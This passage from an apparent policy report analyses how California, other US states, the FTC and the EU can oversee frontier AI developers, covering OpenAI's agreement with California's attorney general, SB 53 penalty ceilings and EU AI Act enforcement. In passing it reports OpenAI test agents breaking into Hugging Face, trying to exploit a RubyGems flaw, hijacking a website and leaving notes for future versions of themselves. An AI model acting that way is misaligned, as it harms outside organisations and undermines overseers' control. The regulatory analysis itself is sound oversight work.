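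Clause 8 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. An ordinary company's directors can weigh the cost of delaying a launch against the danger of going ahead, but OpenAI's directors are supposed to disregard the cost to investors.

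Clauses 9 to 11 concern the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board. The committee oversees safety in model development and deployment, and a contract between the nonprofit and the company must give it an effective right of approval over the company's safety-related actions. It can require safeguards and can halt a release, even if the model is within the risk thresholds that would otherwise allow its release. OpenAI must send the attorney general the contract and any material amendment, and must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

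The committee's power to stop a release is the closest thing in California to a power to refuse a frontier model, but OpenAI's own directors hold it. The attorney general cannot tell the committee how to vote. If OpenAI released a model after the committee had ordered it to stop, he would have a strong case that the company had broken the agreement. If the committee approved a reckless release, he would have to argue that its members had ignored the mission, which is much harder to prove.

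The committee's independence is also limited. Its chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, must sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's. The chair can attend the company's board meetings and must receive all the safety information that its directors get. But clause 14 requires only one other nonprofit director to stay off the company's board, so the rest can serve on both. OpenAI had a year to meet this requirement.

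Clause 18 gives the attorney general regular access to OpenAI's leaders. Senior people from the company must be available to meet his office every quarter, and more often if needed, while members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must also provide timely information about its operations and its progress towards its mission. The regular meetings let him ask about a danger before he has grounds for a subpoena. However, the clause doesn't list documents that OpenAI must bring or mention safety incidents.

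Clause 19 requires 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to four kinds of change:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- an amendment that materially weakens the nonprofit's special shares, including its sole right to appoint the company's directors
- a move of either headquarters out of California

Releasing a dangerous model is not one of the transactions that require this notice. Clause 20 lets the attorney general hire outside experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review those transactions. He can't use it to have specialists examine a model or a test environment, which is the help his office would have needed most after the Hugging Face breach.

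Either side can take a dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court under clause 24, and neither can end the agreement alone under clause 27. The agreement has no schedule of fines. A judge could presumably order OpenAI to comply, but the remedies are otherwise uncertain. OpenAI might argue that some clauses only describe its corporate structure, because the document calls them "Representations", but the words "It is therefore agreed" just above the clauses make that argument difficult.

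The attorney general's promise in clause 22 not to object to the reorganization was also conditional on OpenAI not having left out any material facts. The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported that in May 2026 a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked him to investigate OpenAI's contract with Cerebras and whether OpenAI had withheld details of it from his office. If it had, Bonta could argue that his promise no longer held. Undoing a completed reorganization would be drastic, so the condition is probably more useful to him as a threat in negotiations.

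### Why OpenAI's rivals have fewer duties

SB 53 applies to Anthropic, Google and Meta as it does to OpenAI, but Bonta has no comparable agreement with them. No charity controls these companies, and none of them needed him to let a reorganization go ahead unopposed. If one of them decides to release a model despite its safety staff's doubts, it doesn't have to answer to a nonprofit's safety committee whose powers are set out in an agreement with the state.

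OpenAI alone has these duties because of a historical accident. Other developers' models have also broken into outside organizations' systems, so the danger doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI could fairly call this uneven, but it chose to raise money and recruit staff as a nonprofit, and the duties are among the conditions of changing that structure.

The agreement didn't prevent the Hugging Face breach, which happened less than nine months after Bonta signed it, and he still needed a subpoena. If OpenAI withheld as much as he alleges, it may also have broken its promise to provide timely information, although the caption of his lawsuit doesn't cite the agreement. The committee may have privately delayed or changed other releases, but the public may never find out because OpenAI's required annual reports only have to show progress towards its mission.

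Bonta could seek similar terms from other developers by settling claims against them, but he would first need evidence against each company. A settlement that a judge adopts as an order would be stronger than the 2025 agreement, because a company that broke it could be held in contempt of court.

### States without a frontier AI law

Attorneys general in other states made demands of OpenAI before Bonta announced his formal investigation, and without any law like SB 53. At the start of August 2026, 15 of them, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They told the company to preserve all materials relating to the Hugging Face attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). City & State PA (2026) reported that the request covered the unreleased model and how OpenAI discovered the incident.

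A preservation letter has no penalty attached, but it makes destroying evidence much riskier. If a company deletes logs after receiving one, a court in a later case can punish the company or assume that the logs were damaging to its case. Sending a letter early is worthwhile when AI agents are involved, because the most useful evidence may be in records of what the agents did. Those records take up a lot of storage, and a company might otherwise delete them routinely.

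Alabama, a member of the group, went further. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* contains 16 requests. OpenAI must describe its safety measures during the test, identify every system involved, and hand over materials on how it found out and on any other unauthorized intrusions by its models. One request covers notes that agents apparently left for future versions of themselves. The person who compiles the answers must provide an affidavit of compliance.

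Alabama used a general consumer protection law to ask for far more information than California's incident form collects, including much of what outside experts wanted to know after the breach. A state can therefore seek detailed information about an incident without a frontier AI law, but it first has to learn that the incident happened.

Two of Alabama's requests relate to whistleblowers. OpenAI must name every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing, and produce the related documents. This could reveal warnings that never reached a regulator. But these employees didn't choose to go to the state, and OpenAI would have to compile a list of its internal critics to answer. Alabama might have got much of the benefit by asking for the complaints with the names removed.

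OpenAI could challenge the subpoena by arguing that a failed experiment in its own research systems was not a consumer transaction, or that it had little to do with Alabama. Alabama could reply that its residents pay for ChatGPT and may have relied on OpenAI's safety claims. No court is known to have ruled on the subpoena, and what OpenAI has handed over is not public.

Other states have used similar laws against OpenAI's released products. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in June, accusing them of releasing a product they knew could harm consumers, Smalley reports. By mid-November at least eight states were suing over ChatGPT, according to Boone. They allege it hurts children, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages people to harm themselves or others. Few of these harms would meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The suits might still affect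 frontier safety indirectly if they force OpenAI to disclose how it decides a model is ready to release.

Fifteen states acting together can share work and put more pressure on a company than any one state. But they can also ask overlapping questions in different formats and reach incompatible settlements. A developer might prefer one demanding regulator to a dozen that improvise, which gives the industry a reason to support a national law.

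### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the national ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Reports of a widening FTC probe into OpenAI and other developers appeared a day before California announced its subpoena, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

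The FTC's inquiry includes companies that California has not sued, and a single investigation can cover the whole country. The inquiry lets the agency compare what several developers promised with what they did, which would help test OpenAI's claim that everyone has the same problem. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. If so, an investigation can change a developer's behavior before anyone proves a violation.

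The FTC cannot enforce SB 53, and it has no special duty to look for catastrophic risk. A developer that never made a public promise about a particular danger would be hard to charge with deception. The FTC could call its conduct unfair, but it would then have to show that the conduct caused or was likely to cause substantial injury to consumers. But SB 53 requires developers to publish frameworks, and these contain specific public statements that the FTC and other states can check for deception under their own laws.

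### Staff and discretion

An attorney general who wants to challenge a frontier developer needs staff who can read agent logs and test results. In February 2026 Bonta said he was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, by Hirst and Hossain, describes plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". The number of such staff now working there is not public. The OpenAI complaint lists eight lawyers besides Bonta, which is a respectable team for one case, but OpenAI can afford many more. Unlike New York's law, SB 53 does not charge developers a fee to fund enforcement.

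The programme's first well-known target was xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In January, Bonta's office sent it a cease-and-desist letter because its chatbot Grok was producing sexualized images of adults and possibly of minors without their consent. The office acted within weeks in that case, took about seven weeks to announce a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and has taken no public action on either of the Midas Project's framework complaints.

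Three examples are too few to prove a pattern, and confidential investigations may be under way. But a prosecutor with limited staff has good reason to put cases like the Grok images and the Hugging Face attack ahead of the framework complaints. Both had identifiable victims, and it was obvious what had gone wrong. The framework complaints depend on the meaning of phrases such as "large-scale internal deployment", and nobody has shown that the alleged breaches hurt anyone.

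SB 53 was meant to penalize a developer that abandons a safeguard, even if the danger has not yet materialized. The act does not require the attorney general to bring such a case or to explain why he hasn't. This discretion protects companies from lawsuits over trivial slips and lets him wait for a case he can win. But a developer might violate its framework for years without consequences if successive attorneys general have more urgent work.

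California's attorney general may have only a year to seek a penalty under SB 53. The law sets no deadline for suing, but the state generally has one year to sue for a statutory penalty, compared with four years under the Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, so the state's right to seek an SB 53 penalty over that release may expire in February 2027, unless OpenAI agrees to extend the time or a court decides that the year began later.

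## Penalty ceilings measured against developers' revenue

If Bonta sues over GPT-5.3-Codex before that deadline and proves a single violation, OpenAI will owe at most $1 million under SB 53. At its recent sales rate, the company takes in that much in about ten minutes. The total could be larger if a court counts more than one violation, but the act has no rule for counting them.

### How the sums came down

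California's first attempt, the vetoed SB 1047, would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for repeat offences, according to the September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the ceilings would have started at roughly $10 million and $30 million, and would have reached $100 million and $300 million for a model that cost $1 billion. New York's original RAISE bill used flat sums of $10 million and $30 million.

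SB 53 originally left the penalty amounts blank. A July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives the penalty scale that Wiener then agreed to, which depended on whether the developer knew about the violation and whether it created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. By September, lawmakers had replaced this scale with a single ceiling.

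| Kind of violation | Ceiling in July 2025 | Ceiling in the enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, no material risk | $10,000, with 30 days to fix a first violation | $1 million |
| Knowing but no material risk, or unknowing with a material risk | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with a material risk, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, with a material risk, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

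The change lowered the ceiling only for the worst repeat offences, from $10 million to $1 million. For an innocent mistake such as a late report, the ceiling rose a hundredfold, and developers lost the 30 days they had to correct a first mistake. The committee's September analysis describes the change as a cut and lists it among amendments meant to answer the bill's opponents.

As enacted, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* makes the penalty "dependent upon the severity of the violation", so a judge can impose a very small one for a late report. A judge might treat a repeat violation as more severe, but could not exceed the same $1 million ceiling that applies to a first violation.

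New York's negotiated law kept some escalation in penalties, allowing up to $3 million for each violation after the first. Governor Hochul reportedly preferred a flat $1 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*.

### The ceilings as a share of revenue

The main duties in California and New York have a threshold of $500 million in yearly revenue. For a developer at that threshold, California's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue, or about seventeen and a half hours of sales. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion, it is 0.002%, or about ten minutes of sales. The EU's ceiling is 3% of yearly revenue, so it grows with the company. For the $50 billion developer, it is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum.

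The companies report their revenue in different ways:

- **OpenAI.** The company is not publicly traded, so there is no securities filing to use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives its annual pace at the end of November. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), citing an unnamed source, gives a quarterly figure that implies a somewhat lower pace of $40 billion.
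- **Anthropic.** Its amended prospectus shows revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Four such quarters would make $68 billion.
- **xAI.** Its owner, SpaceX, had AI revenue of $7.6 billion in the third quarter, according to Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026), or $30.4 billion at a yearly pace. That includes leasing computing power to others as well as the chatbot Grok.
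- **Alphabet and Meta.** The figures come from their annual reports for 2025 and include advertising and everything else the companies sell. SB 53's revenue test also counts a developer's whole business and its affiliates.

| Company | Yearly revenue | $1 million as a share of revenue | Time to take in $1 million | 3% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (AI business only) | $30.4 billion | 0.0033% | 17 minutes | $0.9 billion |
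| OpenAI | $50 billion | 0.002% | 10.5 minutes | $1.5 billion |
| Anthropic | $68 billion | 0.0015% | 8 minutes | $2.0 billion |
| Meta | $201 billion | 0.0005% | 2.6 minutes | $6.0 billion |
| Alphabet | $403 billion | 0.00025% | 1.3 minutes | $12.1 billion |

New York's penalty ceiling rises to $3 million for later violations. OpenAI would take in that much revenue in about half an hour, and Alphabet in about four minutes.

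The Straits Times notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have historically calculated revenue differently, so the comparison between them is rough. But only a very large correction would change the result. If OpenAI's true revenue were half the figure in the table, it would still earn enough in 21 minutes to pay the maximum California penalty.

A fixed ceiling also shrinks each year as a share of a growing company's revenue. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, according to Almazora's *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (2026), so a $1 million penalty was 0.02% of that year's sales. At the company's late-2026 sales pace, the same penalty is about a fifteenth of that share. SB 53 has no clause that raises the ceiling with revenue or inflation.

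The EU's ceiling rises with a developer's revenue after a delay, because it depends on turnover in the preceding financial year. For a fine in 2026, Anthropic's ceiling is 3% of its 2025 revenue, or about $138 million, much less than the $2 billion in the table. But Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so its ceiling for a fine in 2027 will be at least $1 billion.

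A company with an operating loss could argue that a percentage of sales exaggerates what it can pay. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, but Nolan also reports that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters, equivalent to about 600 maximum penalties under SB 53.

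### How large a fine has to be to deter

A fine that is a small share of revenue can still be large enough, so it has to be compared with what the offender gains. A parking fine is a tiny part of most drivers' incomes, but it works if wardens are common and the driver saves only a few dollars by parking illegally.

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of this in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He treated offenders as people who weigh the gain from an offence against the likely punishment, which depends on both its size and the chance of receiving it. For a law that charges by the violation, the condition for deterring a developer that cares only about its average profit is:

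p × n × F ≥ G

Here p is the chance that the state penalizes the developer, n is the number of violations the court counts, F is the fine for each violation, and G is what the developer gains by breaking the rule.

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue has promised a safety test that would delay a new model by five weeks. If the model would raise revenue by 1%, or about $500 million a year, the delay would cost about $50 million in sales. The net loss would be smaller because the company would avoid the expense of running the model during those weeks, but it might also lose customers to a rival that released first. So $50 million is a reasonable round figure for G.

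If the developer thinks it has a one-in-four chance of a penalty, and expects the maximum fine for each violation, the condition becomes:

0.25 × n × $1 million ≥ $50 million

The number of violations, n, must therefore be at least 200. Skipping one test looks much more like one violation than 200. With n = 1, the expected fine is $250,000, which leaves the company $49.75 million ahead.

A one-in-four chance of a penalty is probably an overestimate, since no SB 53 penalty is known so far. If the chance were one in twenty, the court would have to count 1,000 violations. Better detection alone can't solve the problem, because the court would have to count 50 violations even if a penalty were certain.

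New York's law comes closer to deterring the breach but also falls short. In the same example, a court that imposed $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one would have to find 68 violations to deter it. The EU's ceiling for this company is $1.5 billion, and a single fine of that size would deter the breach if the chance of receiving it were just over 3%. The Commission would rarely have reason to impose the maximum, but a much smaller fine could still take away the gain.

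Becker's account also implies that a state can make up for weak detection by raising fines, which costs it less than hiring more investigators. SB 53's ceiling prevents California from doing this. If skipping the test counted as one violation and had a one-in-four chance of detection, California would need a fine of $200 million to deter it. That is 0.4% of the company's revenue, well below the EU's maximum percentage.

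The formula treats a company as a single calculating decision-maker, but the manager who decides to skip a test may care more about her own career than about the company's average profit. It also leaves out legal fees and other costs of being sued. These would make a breach less attractive, but they would have to be very large to close the gap between $250,000 and $50 million.

### How a court might count violations

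SB 53 caps the penalty for each violation, so the maximum total depends on the number of violations. The penalty section does not define what counts as a single violation, and no court has interpreted it. The state and a developer could therefore propose very different counts.

Violations are easiest to count when documents are missing. A developer that released three models without compliant transparency reports would have committed three violations, with a maximum total penalty of $3 million. If the attorney general proved three violations from the Midas Project's September complaint and got the maximum for each, OpenAI would owe $3 million, or about half an hour's revenue.

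Penalties for unreported incidents would most naturally be counted per incident. Even if all the 80 or more losses of control that OpenAI admitted to the state had been reportable, and it had reported none, the maximum penalty would have been a little over $80 million, or about 14 hours of its revenue.

Violations of a framework are harder to count. Suppose a developer promises ten tests for every model and skips all of them for two models. The developer could argue that it committed one violation because it failed to comply with one framework. The attorney general could argue for two violations, one per model, or twenty, one per skipped test. The act's instruction to read it liberally favours the state, and counting each broken promise would also fit a law that makes developers keep their promises. Even so, a $20 million penalty for twenty violations is far below the likely value of releasing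 two models early.

#### Counting by the day

The attorney general could reach a much larger total by counting each day of a continuing breach. If a developer ran a model internally for 200 days without a safeguard it had promised, the ceiling would be $200 million, exactly the amount needed in the worked example. The one-year deadline for suing would probably limit the count to about 365 days for each breach.

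SB 53's wording makes this argument difficult. A developer would point out that the act doesn't mention daily penalties, while California's lawmakers have written them into other laws, including the neighbouring act on AI-generated content. California's *Financial Code section 5310* allows a $1 million ceiling to rise by up to $1 million for each day a violation continues, to a maximum of $5 million, and has a separate rule for violators that profited. *Cal. Health & Saf. Code § 78470* (2022) sets a penalty of up to $25,000 for each separate false statement in a required report, "or for continuing violations, for each day".

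The state could respond that a duty to "comply with" a framework applies every day the framework is in force. That reading is plausible, but a court would probably hesitate to infer a penalty of $1 million a day that the legislature did not write. Daily counting is also hard to apply when a developer skips a test before a release, because it is unclear whether the breach ends on release day or continues until someone runs the test.

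#### Counting by the person

California's consumer-protection laws set a small maximum penalty for each violation, but the state's courts have allowed very large counts of violations. The false-advertising statute, *Business and Professions Code section 17536*, allows up to $2,500 per violation, the same amount the state seeks from OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law. Neither statute defines a single violation, so judges have decided case by case what counts as one.

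In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about deceptive door-to-door sales of encyclopedias, the California Supreme Court counted one violation per person who heard the misrepresentations, however many falsehoods each heard. Violations are harder to count for a newspaper advertisement, since most subscribers never notice it. In *People v. Superior Court (Olson)* (1979), an appeals court rejected a count based on circulation alone in favor of one based on the people who read the advertisement or responded to it.

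The largest totals come from products sold to many people. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted each deceptive communication, such as a brochure or a set of instructions, as a violation and charged $1,250 for each. The appeals court removed the violations based on sales conversations because the state had not proved what the sales staff said, but more than 240,000 violations remained. The total is about 302 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

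Courts don't always choose the unit that produces the most violations. In *People v. Overstock.com* (2017), a case about misleading price comparisons on a shopping website, the trial judge counted violations by day instead of by customer. An appeals court upheld the resulting penalty of about $6.8 million.

These cases are hard to apply to SB 53. Counting each reader as a separate violation makes sense at $2,500 per violation, but at $1 million, the maximum penalty for one misleading sentence in a system card with 10,000 readers would be $10 billion. A court would almost certainly count each publication instead, so a company that repeated the sentence in a blog post and a letter to lawmakers would have committed three violations.

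The constitutional ban on excessive fines would also limit penalties based on a very high count of violations. In *People ex rel. Lockyer v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2005), the California Supreme Court told judges to consider the defendant's culpability, the relation between the harm and the penalty, the penalties in similar laws, and the defendant's ability to pay. A frontier developer's wealth would therefore help the state defend a large total. But a developer that skipped a test without hurting anyone would have a good argument that a billion-dollar penalty was disproportionate.

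The consumer cases are more directly relevant to the suit against OpenAI. At $2,500 per violation, the state needs only 400 violations to match the maximum SB 53 penalty, and a very large number of Californians use ChatGPT. If the court counted a violation for each Californian who relied on a misleading safety assurance, the older consumer law could produce a much larger penalty than SB 53. But the state would have to show who saw the assurance, and most ChatGPT users have probably never opened a system card, whereas Johnson & Johnson sent its brochures to doctors and patients.

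A successful SB 53 case will probably involve between one and a few dozen violations, which would put the ceiling in the low tens of millions of dollars at most. The attorney general would have to count each day of a violation separately to exceed that, and the statute's text offers little support for doing so.

### Whether a low ceiling is a mistake

In a joint letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations called a $1 million penalty excessive for "a possible paperwork error". They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation and wanted enforcement to focus on material failures.

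They have a point about paperwork, since nobody is in more danger if a developer publishes an otherwise complete report two days late. The threat of a seven-figure penalty might also lead the developer to spend money on lawyers that it could have spent on testing. The severity rule should keep the actual penalty small, but the company can't be sure of that in advance. Other California laws give judges more guidance. California's *Business and Professions Code section 16755.1*, part of the state's antitrust law, also has a $1 million ceiling for each violation, but it lists factors for setting the amount, including how long the misconduct lasted and how persistent it was.

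The argument does not justify the same ceiling for serious breaches, such as knowingly skipping a promised biological-weapons test, which SB 53's penalty section also covers. The July 2025 scale handled the difference better, with $10,000 for harmless slips and much more for knowing and dangerous violations. Its top sums were still too low, because in the example above a court would have had to count 21 violations to reach a deterrent penalty, even at $10 million for each one after the first. California could restore the scale and replace the top sum with a percentage of revenue.

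Another defence of the low ceiling is that a finding of breach costs a company more than the fine, because customers, investors and other regulators would react. In the worked example, with one violation and a one-in-four chance, those reactions would have to cost the company about $199 million on top of the $1 million fine to deter the violation. That is possible for a company of this size, but if the deterrent comes mostly from these reactions, the attorney general has little control over it, and a developer that has already lost the public's trust may have less to fear.

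The most serious objection to raising the ceiling is that a larger fine for breaking a promise gives developers more reason to leave it out of their frameworks. But a low ceiling doesn't seem to be enough to preserve specific promises, since OpenAI moved to a more general policy while California's ceiling was only $1 million. The prospect of an EU fine of more than $1 billion may have influenced OpenAI's lawyers more than SB 53 did.

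A larger fine could encourage developers to report incidents, because they can't lawfully avoid the duty to report by promising less, and hiding an incident is itself a violation. If the maximum fine for concealment is $1 million and disclosure might bring lawsuits from several states, a company that thinks only about money will often prefer to conceal. A much higher ceiling for concealment would make reporting more attractive, although developers might also investigate possible incidents less.

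California could therefore raise its penalty ceilings only for false statements, hidden incidents and knowing breaches that create a serious danger, and reduce the penalty for a developer that promptly reports its own breach. A company that discovered it had skipped a test would then face a smaller penalty if it told the state before an employee did.

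## What the European AI Office can do behind the code of practice

EU law already provides for the large fines that California law lacks, but the European Commission can impose them only for breaches of the AI Act. The code of practice is separate and voluntary, so a developer that breaks a commitment in it has not automatically broken the law. To fine the developer, the Commission would have to show that it also breached a duty in the Act.

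The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, whatever they have promised in their own frameworks. The Commission can therefore object when a developer promises too little. California's attorney general can penalize a developer for breaking its framework, but can't object to how little the developer promised in it.

### Duties that apply without a signature

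The Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A company based elsewhere must generally appoint a representative in the EU, so the Commission has someone to send its questions to.

Articles 53 and 54 set duties for all general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. Its broadest clause requires the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks that "may stem from the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model.

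Providers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The AI Office should therefore hear about a new frontier model before its release.

### Who signed the code

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI, which Soares lists as X, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

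A full signatory can cite the code as evidence that it meets its duties, and the AI Office can focus on whether the company follows the code. xAI can rely on the code this way only for safety. It has to show compliance in some other way for documentation and copyright, which the other two chapters cover.

Meta has not signed any part of the code. If one of its models has systemic risk, *Article 55* requires the company to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Meta can design its own procedures and doesn't have to follow the code's deadlines, but it must persuade the Commission that those procedures are good enough. The Commission has also warned companies outside the code that they may receive more requests for information.

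Signing the code is voluntary, but refusing does not lower the maximum fine, so a company that did not intend to manage systemic risk would gain little by staying out.

### What signatories send to the AI Office

The safety and security chapter starts with a framework much like the one SB 53 requires. A signatory defines risk tiers for its models, decides which levels of risk are acceptable, and promises to go ahead with a model only if its risks meet those criteria. As in California, the company sets the thresholds. But the AI Office gets an unredacted copy of the framework and can argue that a very permissive threshold does not meet the Act's duty to mitigate risks.

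For each model, the signatory also writes a report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable and includes its evaluation results and chosen safeguards. The AI Office should have the report by the time the model goes on the market. A signatory acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The code normally requires independent outside evaluations but allows exceptions, such as for a model similar to one already shown to be safe.

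A signatory doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release a model and doesn't have to wait for a response. If a developer skipped a promised biological-weapons test, the gap in its report would reach specialists with the power to ask about it. California's SB 53, by contrast, relies mostly on a watchdog or an employee to notice the skipped test.

Serious incidents are the one part of this reporting that the Act itself requires, so Meta has the same basic duty as OpenAI. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

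- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay". Under the code, this means a first report within two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other harms. Signatories then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

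The reports must describe the chain of events, the model's part in it, the causes as far as the company knows them, and what the company plans to do. California's form requires much less. The Commission has published a template for European reports and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That assurance removes one reason for a company's lawyers to advise against filing, though the Commission could still investigate based on the facts in a report.

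### Which incidents OpenAI reported

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Cal OES considered the same breach to be below California's reporting threshold. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) agree in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable under the AI Act, but warn that future incidents may not be.

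OpenAI has not formally reported every incident to the AI Office. In September, independent security researchers disclosed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the alleged attempts. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. OpenAI also filed no report about the German website that its agents had turned into a message board.

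The law is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. Euractiv acknowledges this in its article, though its headline treats the missing RubyGems report as a failure to follow the rules. An attempted attack with no known damage doesn't obviously lead to any of the four harms in the Act. OpenAI seems to read the law as covering only incidents like the Hugging Face breach, which is a narrow but defensible interpretation.

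The AI Office therefore has the same weakness as Cal OES: the developer decides first whether an event must be reported. Unlike Cal OES, it can demand the facts and test that decision. The Commission had already warned developers at the start of September to take incident reporting seriously.

### Questions, evaluations and recalls

The Commission's online edition of the AI Act lists the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, from requesting documents to taking a model off the market. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, does the supervisory work, but the Commission takes the formal decisions.

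Suppose the developer that skipped its biological-weapons test releases the model in Europe. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation the company must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for a misleading answer. The AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first.

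The company has to answer the request, and the Commission can fine it for ignoring the request or answering incompletely. In California, the attorney general has to ask a judge to enforce a subpoena before a company can be punished for ignoring it. If the Commission requested the test records, it would soon learn whether the test took place, or the company would be liable for hiding that it hadn't.

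#### Testing the model

If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting the board of national representatives that advises on the Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In the example, the AI Office could run the missing biological-weapons test.

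Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and access to source code. The Commission's much more detailed procedural rules, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let it ask for access to the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, and for every level of access that the company's employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the company can't learn which tests they ran.

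These terms are far better than those OpenAI set for METR and Redwood Research for their investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Under the European rules, the Commission sets the conditions, and a company may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations. It must consider whether they have had contracts with the developer, or with any other provider, in at least the previous 12 months. This helps prevent conflicts of interest, but the people who know frontier models best have often worked with the companies that build them. METR's work with OpenAI, for example, might count against it. The rules do not ban such experts outright, so the Commission has some room to put expertise ahead of independence.

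#### Changing or removing it

*Article 93* lets the Commission request three kinds of action "where necessary and appropriate":

- measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54
- measures to mitigate risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk in the EU
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it

The word "request" is misleadingly polite, since the Commission can fine a company that refuses.

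The first item on the list omits Article 55, which contains the safety duties for the most capable models. The Commission therefore can't use it to make the developer in the example run its biological-weapons test. Instead, the Commission would have to evaluate the model and find cause for serious concern, or fine the developer for breaching Article 55 and rely on the fine to change the developer's behaviour.

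Oddly, the AI Act doesn't make a recall depend on an evaluation. Read literally, it lets the Commission request a recall with less preparation than it needs to request a safeguard. A court would probably still expect strong evidence that removing a model was necessary and appropriate, so in practice the Commission would want to evaluate first.

A recall would also leave some of the danger in place, because it only removes a model from the EU market. The developer could still sell the model elsewhere and use it internally in San Francisco. The Hugging Face attack came from a test inside OpenAI, which a recall wouldn't have stopped. The threat of a recall puts pressure on a company through lost sales, so it gives the AI Office a lot of leverage over a popular model but very little over one the company never meant to release.

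#### Commitments in place of orders

If a developer proposes mitigation measures during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding by a formal decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The developer avoids a finding that it broke the law, and the Commission gets commitments more specific than Article 55's general language. In the example, the developer might commit to a biological-weapons test before every future release.

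It is less clear what happens if the developer breaks a binding commitment. The Commission can reopen its case, and it can take commitments into account when it sets a fine. But the grounds for a fine include failing to comply with "a measure requested under Article 93". A developer could argue that a commitment it offered is not a requested measure, so the Commission must still prove the underlying breach of the Act.

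#### Stopping a release

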